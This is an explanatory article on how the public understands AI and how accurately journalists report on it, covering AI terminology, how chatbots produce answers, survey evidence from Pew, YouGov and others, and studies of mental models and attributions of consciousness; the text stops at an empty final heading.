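# Public understanding of AI and the accuracy of AI journalism

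## What "AI" covers and how news of it reaches the public

Artificial intelligence (AI) commonly refers to computer systems that do tasks people think require intelligence. Public understanding of AI is what people outside the field think the term covers, how they think the systems work, and what they expect from them. Some of this understanding comes from using AI products. Much of the rest comes from the news, because few people read technical papers or test models themselves.

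Critics of AI journalism often object to its tone, saying the press is too excited or too gloomy. Tone is separate from accuracy. A cheerful article about a medical scanner may have every fact right, while a sceptical one may rest on a test score that is a year out of date. Influence on lawmakers is separate too, since an accurate story may change nothing and an inaccurate one may come up in a committee hearing. A reporter can credit a system with an ability it lacks or deny it one it has, and both mistakes are equally bad.

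### Kinds of AI

No sharp line separates AI from other software. The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began looking for a definition in 2018 and settled on a broad one, which they revised in 2023. The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", whether those are predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both programs that learn from data and programs whose rules a person wrote by hand, such as a driving system with a rule to stop at red lights. Ordinary usage is narrower and changes over time. For example, software that turns a scanned page into text relies on textbook AI methods, but the public no longer thinks of it as AI.

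Five terms come up again and again in surveys and news stories:

| Term | What it covers | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (AI) | Computer systems that do tasks that seem to need intelligence | A bank's software stops a suspicious card payment |
| Generative AI | AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code | A program draws a birthday card from a description |
| Large language model (LLM) | A model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions and solve problems | A shop's website condenses hundreds of customer reviews into a paragraph |
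| Chatbot | A product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude through which a person converses with a language model | A tenant asks ChatGPT to explain a clause in a lease |
| Agent | A language model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little supervision | A language model finds a fault in a program, repairs it and tests the repair |

The terms are roughly nested. Generative AI is one part of AI, a language model is one kind of generative AI, and a chatbot contains a language model. An agent is a language model used for a different purpose than a chatbot.

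Much of AI has no chat window. Fraud detection software scores a card payment by comparing it with the customer's earlier payments and with known frauds, and the bank blocks the payment or sends a text message if the score is above a certain level. A music service recommends the next song based on what the listener and people with similar habits have played. A driverless car combines data from cameras and other sensors to detect a cyclist ahead, estimates where the cyclist will be in two seconds, and steers accordingly.

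Chatbots were the first technology to come to mind for 29% of US adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more than any other answer. Treating one kind of AI, usually the chatbot, as if it were all of AI is conflation, and it weakens arguments. For example, "AI makes things up" is a fair warning about language models but means very little for a fraud detector, whose errors are false alarms and missed frauds.

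Journalists add to the confusion when they write "AI" without saying what kind they mean. Joanna Kao, an editor at the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, made this complaint at a Reuters Institute event in March 2026. *The AI stories we tell* (2026), a trade-press account of the event, reports her argument that readers of such stories cannot judge whether the right kind of AI is being used on a problem, or who gains from it. The account also attributes some of the vagueness to technology companies, which benefit when the public knows little about the details. That claim is harder to check, because reporters on tight deadlines can also be vague without any company influencing them.

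### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model is one part of a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, uses GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers make the model first, in two stages.

The first is pre-training. Developers collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, clean it, and cut it into pieces, each a word or part of a word. The model is a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it produces a probability for every piece that could come next. A training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the text is "The capital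 of France is" and the model gave the correct next piece, "Paris", a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69. At 90%, it would be 0.11. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The training text covers subjects as varied as chemistry, law and gossip, so a model's weights that predict it well end up holding a good deal of information about those subjects. The weights do not contain a stored copy of the documents, although a model can reproduce word for word some passages that appeared often in the text.

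After pre-training, a model does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. The second stage, post-training, trains it to answer them. Developers show it examples of good replies. People also grade or compare its answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model also makes many attempts at problems whose answers software can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers.

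The common phrase "it just predicts the next word" therefore describes the first stage of training well, but not the finished product. The model still produces text one piece at a time, but its developers have adjusted the probabilities according to whether whole answers pleased people or turned out to be right. These two standards can conflict, because people sometimes prefer a confident answer to a true one.

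When someone types a question, the product combines it with the earlier conversation and a set of company instructions that the user normally does not see. The model calculates the odds of each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, adds it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get two differently worded answers. No employee or prepared script supplies the reply, though companies do add filters that block some requests.

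Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* compares models with and without these steps on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. The model without them answered "a sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification for it. The reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before answering "a coffee bean".

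The model's weights don't change after training ends, so they contain nothing about yesterday's election. To answer a question about it, the chatbot needs a web search. The model writes a search request, other software runs the search and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model then composes its reply using both the pages and its weights. An answer written without a search can contain an invented fact, known as a hallucination. An answer written with a search can also repeat an error from a page or misstate what the page says. Whether the chatbot searches depends on the product, the settings and the question. The question "Does a chatbot look things up?" therefore has no single right answer, which is a problem for surveys that test what people believe about chatbots.

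An agent follows the same cycle, but it has more tools, such as a browser and the ability to run programs. It also repeats the cycle many more times before a person looks at the result.

### What AI could do in late 2026

By the end of 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) writes that coding agents became reliable enough for a developer's daily work in November 2025. A year later, in Willison's experience, Claude Fable 5.2 could build any software that a person could clearly describe. AI was less capable at other office work. The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks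 from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this uneven ability "jagged" and adds that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. A news story from these months would be wrong to say that AI struggles with multiplication or that it is ready to take over any office job.

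### The route of a claim

A claim about AI starts with a laboratory, company or academic that has built or measured something and describes it in a press release, paper or post. A journalist turns it into a story, a reader reads the story or only its headline, and a lawmaker hears of it from the news, staff or constituents. Companies also brief lawmakers directly, and many readers see the original post before any reporter does. Each time the claim is passed on, somebody shortens it, and the easiest parts to cut are its conditions: which model was tested, on what tasks, compared with whom, and when.

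An AI company may have the chance to edit an outside evaluation of its model before any reporter sees it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, stated at the start of its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR wrote the draft, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR made two main judgments in the summary. It believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and it thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. A reporter could write an accurate headline about either judgment, but the two headlines would give readers very different impressions.

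Something similar happened to METR's next set of results, eleven days later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published them under the title *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding that they "are getting harder to measure". MIT Technology Review covered the study, and by early afternoon on the day METR published, Newsroom America had posted a condensed version of that story, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The headline continues "but Lag on Judgment", and the summary line beneath it is entirely about failure. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In two steps, the emphasis had shifted from rapid improvement to a story at least half about shortcomings, without anyone needing to get a fact wrong.

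Figures are easier to distort than emphasis. The study updated a chart of what METR calls the "time horizon", and MIT Technology Review remarked that people had often misinterpreted the original. The name adds to the confusion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent should complete successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not show that an agent can work alone for two hours, and an agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes successfully. An agent with that horizon also cannot necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because METR drew its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

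Newsroom America wrote that task length on the original chart doubled every four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the doubling time for software tasks at about seven months. Both figures may be right for different periods, but a reader who sees only one has no way to know that.

A bigger story reached the public the same way in October 2026. On October 6, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released papers on 372 open mathematical problems. On October 9, the news magazine The Week published Barker's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). Its headline included the question "has AI made maths pointless?", and its illustration showed a wrecking ball with OpenAI's logo swinging at a marble pi. A day later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release item by item in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special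 cases. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By then there had been three withdrawals and 14 repairs, and Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal at this level of mathematics.

Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI had put about 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 it solved make up roughly 9%, whereas an earlier announcement from the company had given a rate of 45%. They still call the result "insanely impressive", but readers can't tell how often the model succeeds from a headline that mentions only "hundreds of problems solved".

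Lawmakers can bring a claim back into the news. When a member of parliament quotes a figure in a debate, reporters gain a new and more official source for it, but they rarely restore the conditions that earlier accounts left out.

### Terms from media research

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress and which words to use. The Week framed OpenAI's release as a threat to mathematicians. Another editor could have used the same facts to present it as a triumph of science or as advertising for OpenAI. Fact-checking can't refute a frame like The Week's, because no count of solved problems can show whether mathematics has become pointless.

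Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public and politicians treat as important. It differs from framing, which affects how people interpret an issue. A month of front-page stories about AI may lead a legislature to take up the subject without changing anyone's opinion of it. This influence is hard to prove because politicians also make news. If the amount of AI coverage and the number of AI bills rise together, either may have prompted the other, or some event may have prompted both.

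Most numbers about AI journalism come from content analysis, in which researchers draw a sample of articles, code each one by fixed rules and count the results. The results depend heavily on those rules. A study that counts "hype", for example, has to define it before anyone reads an article, and definitions differ between studies. To check that the rules are clear, two coders work through the same articles separately, and researchers calculate a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the coders' disagreement with what chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A plain percentage of agreement can be misleadingly high because it includes agreement by chance. Two coders who each labelled 90% of articles "positive" at random would still agree on about 82%.

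A high alpha means that the coders applied the rules in the same way. It is not evidence that the articles were correct. To check that, someone has to compare each article with the paper or press release it came from.

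## What people think of when they hear "AI"

Survey results depend on how the pollster words each question and on the rules for coding answers. Three measures are relevant to conflation: what comes to mind first when people hear "AI" (association), whether they can spot AI in products they use (recognition), and whether they can say what a term means (definition). The same person can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a retired engineer might think of ChatGPT first, know that her bank uses AI to catch fraud, and not know what "LLM" stands for.

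### First associations

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Pew had not asked this before, so there is no trend to report. The question came second in the questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026), after one on how much people had heard about AI, and neither question gave a definition or an example. Chatbots came up only later, after questions about thermostats, doorbells and vacuum cleaners. Respondents who named chatbots therefore did so without a prompt from the questionnaire. However, they belonged to a standing panel, so some may have remembered earlier Pew surveys about ChatGPT.

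Most people typed their answer into a text box, and researchers then sorted the answers into categories. Pew's chatbot category includes both the general word and brand names, and its category for robots and science fiction includes films such as "The Terminator". Some answers could fit more than one category. "Gemini" is the name of both a chatbot and the model inside it, and a person who wrote "language models" may have been picturing ChatGPT. Pew doesn't say how it classified such answers. Different decisions might move a few points between categories, but chatbots lead by 21 points.

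| First type of AI that came to mind | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and language models | 6% |
| Internet and technology generally | 4% |
| Negative views of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Ten smaller categories, at 1% or 2% each | 13% |
| Other | 16% |
| No answer | 8% |

Pew's chart shows only the first seven rows of the full results table, which cover 61% of adults. "Other" is the second-largest group, twice the size of robots and science fiction, and Pew has not published what it contains. The ten small categories include virtual assistants and social media at 2% each, and medical care and scams at 1% each. Driverless cars and agents were each below 0.5%. The figure for agents is striking because, by Willison's account, programmers had been relying on them daily since November. Chatbots,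 images and videos, and the separate generative AI row add up to 42%, so generative AI came to mind first for many more people than chatbots alone.

The 29% of Americans who named chatbots may still know that AI includes other things, just as someone who says "robin" when asked for the first bird that comes to mind may still know that penguins are birds. Pew's question asked for a "type" of AI, which implies that there are several. The heading of the results page, Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), is a much broader question, which Pew did not ask.

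Answers to two other questions in the same survey are better evidence. Right after the open question, Pew asked how often people interact with AI, again without giving examples, and 66% said at least several times a week. Only 34% later reported using a chatbot that often. If people answered both questions consistently, about a third of US adults count something besides their own chatbot use as AI, so not everyone strictly equates AI with chatbots. They may not be thinking of anything very different, though, since 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which language models also write.

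The UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, also asked people in summer 2024 for one word that best represented how they felt about AI. "Scary" came first with 444 mentions, followed by "worried" with 289. "Robot" fell from 228 mentions in 2022 to 151 in 2023 and 103 in 2024, and the survey's report suggests that the public may have moved from sensational ideas of AI towards realistic ones. A question about feelings is weak evidence for that, because a person who now writes "scary" may be picturing the same robot as before.

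### Spotting AI in everyday products

*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports on a quiz that Pew gave to 11,004 US adults in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Each of the six questions listed four things, one of which used AI, and also offered "not sure". The share who chose correctly was 68% for fitness trackers, 65% for customer service chatbots, 64% for product recommendations, 62% for cameras that recognise faces, 57% for music playlists and 51% for spam filters. Three in ten people got all six right, and about as many got two or fewer. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six right, compared with 14% of those with no more than a high school diploma.

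The quiz gives no sign that many people at that date thought only chatbots were AI. If they had, the chatbot question should have been by far the easiest, but it came second, within a few points of three others. The quiz was a weak test, though, because the wrong options were often plainly simple things. In the online version, Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, the options for the customer service question are a chatbot, a page of frequently asked questions, a feedback survey and a contact form. A person with only a vague idea of AI could choose correctly by elimination.

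The scores also depend on which answers count as correct. Pew gives no point to someone who regards a spam filter as ordinary software, even though that person may know exactly what the filter does and simply use "AI" more narrowly.

The quiz also casts doubt on figures for "AI use". Among people with perfect scores, 44% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. Some of that gap is real, because high scorers are also online more, but some probably arises because people can report only the AI they recognise.

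Gallup (2025) measured recognition differently, in a survey of 3,975 US adults conducted with Telescope in late 2024. *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025) describes Telescope as an AI investor. Only 36% of respondents said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, but 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counted as AI-enabled, including navigation apps and virtual assistants. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use such products without knowing it.

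The true share of people who realize that these products use AI could be higher or lower than 36%. Streaming services were also on the list, and a viewer may know that software picks the recommendations without thinking of the service as an AI product. Gallup would count that viewer as unaware. But anyone who had used ChatGPT that week could truthfully say yes without knowing that a navigation app involves AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, overlooked this when it wrote that 36% "realize that these products use AI". Tech Brew (2025) got the result backwards, reporting that 64% of people said they had used products with AI in them, when 64% was the share who had not said so.

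Both surveys are now old, and the questions Pew has published from its 2026 survey do not repeat the quiz. Instead, Pew told people that some thermostats use AI to learn heating patterns and then asked whether they had one. On this measure, 18% of adults have an AI doorbell, 13% an AI vacuum cleaner and 11% an AI thermostat. Because Pew told people that these devices can use AI, the figures describe ownership and can't show whether the rise of chatbots has made people better or worse at noticing other AI.

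### Knowing what the terms mean

On April 7, 2026, YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans that tools like ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs and asked what the letters stand for. Only 34% identified "large language model", and 48% were not sure. Age mattered more than experience with AI, as 60% of Generation Z and 18% of Baby Boomers answered correctly, compared with 41% of people who used AI every day.

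This result shows that a journalist who writes "LLM" without explaining it will confuse most readers. YouGov also takes it as evidence of a gap between using AI and being literate in it, but the question is too narrow to show that. Many drivers who understand what anti-lock brakes do could not say what "ABS" stands for, and a person can memorise "large language model" without knowing what one is.

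British surveys have asked people to rate their own understanding of AI. In the UK tracker, 71% said in 2024 that they could explain AI at least partly, up from 57% in 2022. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reported an Ipsos survey of 1,189 adults from earlier in 2024, in which 17% said they could explain it in detail and another 63% said they could explain it partially. The published questions did not ask anyone to give the explanation. There is reason to doubt these self-ratings, because 71% of adults in the tracker also said they knew little or nothing about how data is used to train AI.

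### Awareness, use and attitudes since 2022

Pew's surveys give the longest run of US figures:

| Date of survey | Heard or read a lot about AI | Use ChatGPT | Use any chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | | |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 18% | |
| February–March 2024 | | 23% | |
| August 2024 | 40% | | 33% |
| February–March 2025 | | 34% | |
| June 2025 | 47% | | |
| February 2026 | 48% | 44% | 49% |

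Pew changed its wording in 2026, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Until then, the question about awareness opened with a short description of AI that mentioned recognising speech and pictures. In its questions about use, Pew used to ask whether people had "ever used" a chatbot and now asks whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could have said yes to the old version and no to the new one, so the change may hide some of the growth. The increase is far too large to be explained by the new wording.

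In December 2022, 55% of Americans said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, compared with 66% in 2026. Hardly anyone can have been using ChatGPT regularly in its first weeks, so most of the 2022 group were thinking of other things. The description of AI at the start of the 2022 questionnaire may have suggested some of those things.

The public is wary of AI. In 2026, 40% of US adults expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 31% expected the good and bad to be equal. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Two-thirds had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little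 or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Using chatbots doesn't necessarily make people like AI. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use them, at 66%, but also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society.

It is hard to know what these people were judging, because Pew asked about AI's effect on society very soon after asking for a first association. They may have been rating whatever they had just typed, such as "ChatGPT" or "Terminator". Pew has both answers from each respondent, so it could compare the ratings of people who typed "ChatGPT" with those of people who typed "Terminator".

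### How a question can define AI

Many of Pew's later questions refer to "artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots", often adding "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". The examples are helpful because an office worker who uses Copilot every day may not think of it as a chatbot. But respondents who read this phrase repeatedly get practice in associating "AI" with "chatbot", as do people who read headlines about the results. A pollster could easily measure this effect by asking half the sample for their first association with AI at the start of the questionnaire and the other half after the chatbot questions.

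The *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), by experts convened by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, advises against asking people simply "Have you used AI?" Respondents may not know what counts as AI, or that they have used it. The report recommends asking about conscious use in specific activities, with examples.

The examples in a survey question also shape what respondents count as AI. Brazil's household survey asks about "artificial intelligence tools such as chatGPT", along with Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI. A Brazilian who uses AI only in a navigation app would reasonably answer no. A newspaper that reported the result as the share of Brazilians who "use AI" would follow the questionnaire's wording but conflate AI with chatbots. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, gives similar examples but avoids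 this problem by calling them "generative AI tools".

Survey estimates of AI use can double depending on which examples the question gives. When Fenton and colleagues gave people a list that included predictive text, virtual assistants and online recommendations, 73% had used AI in the past month, compared with 35% for generative AI chatbots alone. In April 2026, YouGov named chatbots, recommendation systems, voice assistants and agents in its question, and 81% of Americans said they had used AI at some point. In February, 49% had told Pew that they use chatbots. YouGov wrote in a heading on its results page that more than four in five Americans use AI every day, but gave 18% for daily use in the text beneath it.

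A pollster can avoid much of this by publishing a separate figure for each type of AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) did so in a survey of 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 56% had used AI that produces human-like text or speech in the past three months, 54% a digital assistant such as Siri or Alexa, 32% AI for making or editing images, video or music, and 14% robotic technology such as a self-driving feature in a car. A reporter who wants one number for "AI use" has to choose one of these and say which type of AI it covers.

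### What a direct test would ask

A direct test of whether people equate AI with chatbots would name several systems one at a time and ask whether each is AI, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the options. The list would need a chatbot and some AI that nobody talks to, such as fraud detection software, a driverless car and a program that looks for tumours in scans. It would also need a few things that are not AI, such as a pocket calculator. A person who equates AI with chatbots would say yes to the chatbot and no to the fraud detection software. Someone who says yes to everything, including the calculator, has a very loose idea of AI. Pew's quiz could not distinguish these people, because respondents knew that every question had exactly one right answer.

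A good test would also ask what people believe about those systems, such as whether fraud detection software invents facts or whether a driverless car learned to drive mainly by reading text from the internet. Someone could sort them all correctly and still assume that every kind of AI has a chatbot's faults.

None of the surveys above includes such a test. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, avoids this problem by asking about particular uses of AI, 17 of them in its first survey round. It found that 59% of people were concerned about AI that determines who is eligible for welfare benefits, up from 44% in 2022/23. Respondents can answer such a question without a general idea of what AI is. The closest thing to a plan for a direct test is an August 2025 call by the ITU's experts for cognitive testing, in which researchers check how people interpret draft questions. The first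 item on the experts' list was how respondents understand the scope and meaning of "AI".

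## How people think a chatbot produces its answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. Searchlight's published analysis dealt with attitudes, but the institute also released the full dataset. Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, went through it for *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and found that 86% of respondents knew what chatbots do, which is write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew how they do it. Searchlight offered four accounts of what AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt:

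| What the AI is doing | Share who chose it | Is it true of a chatbot such as ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Not of the model, but partly true when the chatbot searches the web |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% | Yes, but it leaves out later training, web search and other tools |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | No |
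| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% | No |

Mishra counts only the answer about guessing words as correct, so by his count 72% of Americans got it wrong. Regular AI users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing the guessing answer and 44% the database. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that experience may not help because a chat window shows the reply as a finished block of text and hides the model's separate prediction of each piece. Someone can read thousands of replies without seeing anything that would rule out a database.

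### Testing the answer key

The 72% depends on which answers Mishra counts as correct. Two of the rejected answers are plainly wrong. No person writes ChatGPT's replies, and the 6% figure for that answer may overstate how many people believe it, because a few people in any poll answer carelessly. About as many respondents, 5%, said that chatbots mainly play video games. The script answer is also wrong, but it was true of earlier chatbots. A teaching video from the experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) explains that they followed strict rules that programmers had written. Old customer service bots worked this way.

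The belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database is harder to judge. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) rejects the idea that a model is a giant lookup table, because most of its output recombines patterns from many sources. But a chatbot can include other software besides the model, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer.

By the time of the survey, many Americans had seen AI answers that drew on a search. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, spread from 7 countries to 229 between 2024 and 2025. In the month of Searchlight's survey, 65% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results. Someone who has mostly seen generative AI on a Google results page has good reason to think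 it looks things up. The word "exact" is still wrong, because the model writes new text from the pages the search finds.

Lin accepts next-word prediction, the answer the survey scored as correct, as a description of the mechanism but calls it misleading as a complete account of what a chatbot can do. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which lets a language model query the online services of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. GeneGPT did better because it looked things up in a database, which is what 45% of respondents said AI does.

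"Guessing" is also a loaded word. Someone who has watched a chatbot work through a hard math problem may reject that option because it sounds like an insult, and have to pick a worse one. Respondents had no way to say that a chatbot searches for information and then composes an answer from what it finds, which is the best short description of many current products.

It would be too generous, though, to assume that most of the 45% had web search in mind. Searchlight also asked how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% chose the best answer, that they read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third thought that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. So more than half believed that people had put the rules or the answers in by hand, which fits a stored database much better than a web search. (The 23% were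 partly right, since people do write example answers for the second stage of training.)

The safest reading is that about a quarter of Americans chose an explanation that is wrong for any modern chatbot, and nearly half chose one that is wrong about the underlying model but sometimes partly right about the product built on it. It would be better to ask respondents where a chatbot's answer comes from in a particular case, such as when web search is switched off.

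### Expecting mistakes

Mishra also writes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. He bases this on a question about what "hallucination" means. In response, 51% chose the correct meaning, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. The question tests vocabulary, much like YouGov's question about the letters "LLM". Someone who has never heard the term may still have caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant. Mishra was surprised that non-users did slightly better than users, by 52% to 49%, but that gap is smaller than the survey's margin of error, which is 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for any subgroup.

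A survey two months later asked separately whether people had heard that AI can "hallucinate" and whether they thought it could be wrong. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, found that only 47% of 2,519 US adults had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up. Yet 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and 53% had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Some people agree with any statement in a survey, which may inflate these figures. But that habit can't explain why 68% disagreed, and only 9% agreed, with the statement that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up.

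These results make the database belief look less dangerous. If 45% of adults believe in the database and 74% accept that a definitive answer may be wrong, at least 19% must hold both views, which is at least two in five of those who believe in the database. The two views are compatible because databases contain errors. But these people may not expect a chatbot to invent something entirely, such as a book that nobody wrote, complete with a publisher and a year.

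### Mental models up close

Researchers call a person's working picture of how a system operates a "mental model". Interviews can reveal more of it than a multiple-choice question with four options, though from far fewer people. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to book a New York hotel with ChatGPT, which used an add-on from the travel company Expedia, and with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search. The participants then drew diagrams of where their information went. The drawings fell into four types, based on the chatbot's role. In one type, the chatbot stood for its parent company.

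Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more, even though it involved an outside company. This is evidence that people's ideas about a system are linked to their trust in it. But the finding concerns trust with personal data, and a person can willingly give a chatbot their passport number while doubting its answers.

According to Lin, some people wrongly think that a chatbot learns from everything they type, while others wrongly think that it forgets everything between one reply and the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the company may store notes or logs of a conversation and feed some of them back later. One participant in the PatchLens study typed "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday" into a model with no such storage, so it could not retrieve the name. A commercial chatbot with a memory feature might well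 have got it right, so whether a chatbot remembers a user also depends on the product.

Teaching people how a chatbot produces its answers is hard. Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI, 52 of whom used generative AI at least several times a week. They randomly assigned about half to use PatchLens, a tool that displays a model's provisional predictions at each stage of its calculation, and the rest to use Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of a model's parts. On a 13-question test immediately afterwards, the PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers and the others averaged 8.7. The study had too few participants for that difference to establish which tool taught more.

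PatchLens users had just spent most of an hour in a study about how models produce text, yet the difference between a model producing something and retrieving it was one of the three topics on which they scored lowest. They also overrated their own understanding the most on those three topics. The researchers gave no test beforehand, so how much either group learned is unknown. Lincroft and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every group, even among people who had received no lesson.

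### Metaphors and minds

Most people get their idea of how a chatbot works from a comparison. Lin collects some that journalists, critics and researchers use, including "glorified autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". Several began as more specific arguments. The JPEG comparison likened a chatbot to a compressed image file, which keeps the outline of a picture but loses detail. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of very large models, including the sources of their data and the harm their text might do. Readers who see only the phrases take them as complete descriptions.

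Some metaphors make chatbots seem simpler than they are, while others, such as "superhuman reasoners", make them seem more like people. Lin cites nationally representative studies which found that the public's metaphors for AI are related to trust and adoption, and that people have come to see AI as more human-like over time. A journalist's choice of metaphor may therefore affect whether readers trust and use AI, as well as how they think it works.

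Some people think a chatbot may be conscious. In summer 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that it clearly had none (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025). Of these adults, 43% chose 1, and the other 57% gave it at least some possibility of consciousness. In a survey 13 months earlier, 33% had ruled consciousness out entirely.

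Most people seem to regard ChatGPT as clever but unfeeling. Participants gave it an average of 59 for traits related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for feelings such as fear and hope. The median rating for consciousness was 6, so half the participants were at or very near the bottom of the scale. "Most Americans think ChatGPT may be conscious" would therefore be a defensible but misleading headline for this result.

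Scientists still dispute how far, if at all, current AI systems are conscious, so these answers can't be marked right or wrong as a belief in prewritten scripts can. Ignorance doesn't obviously explain them either. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a research article that compares how people judge animals and machines, cites a finding that people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to language models. It also mentions a Google engineer's 2022 claim that LaMDA, the company's internal chatbot, was sentient, which Google rejected.

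Colombatto and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect what people do. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw one attributed to ChatGPT and could then change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When it conflicted with their own answer, they switched in 58% of cases and ended up no more accurate than before.

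In one experiment, people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, but people who rated it as more conscious did not. Consciousness ratings had a correlation of −0.10 with taking advice and 0.25 with saying they trusted ChatGPT in general, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The experiment found no sign that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people more likely to follow its advice, though a poll that asked only about trust would have suggested that it does.

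### From a database to misplaced trust

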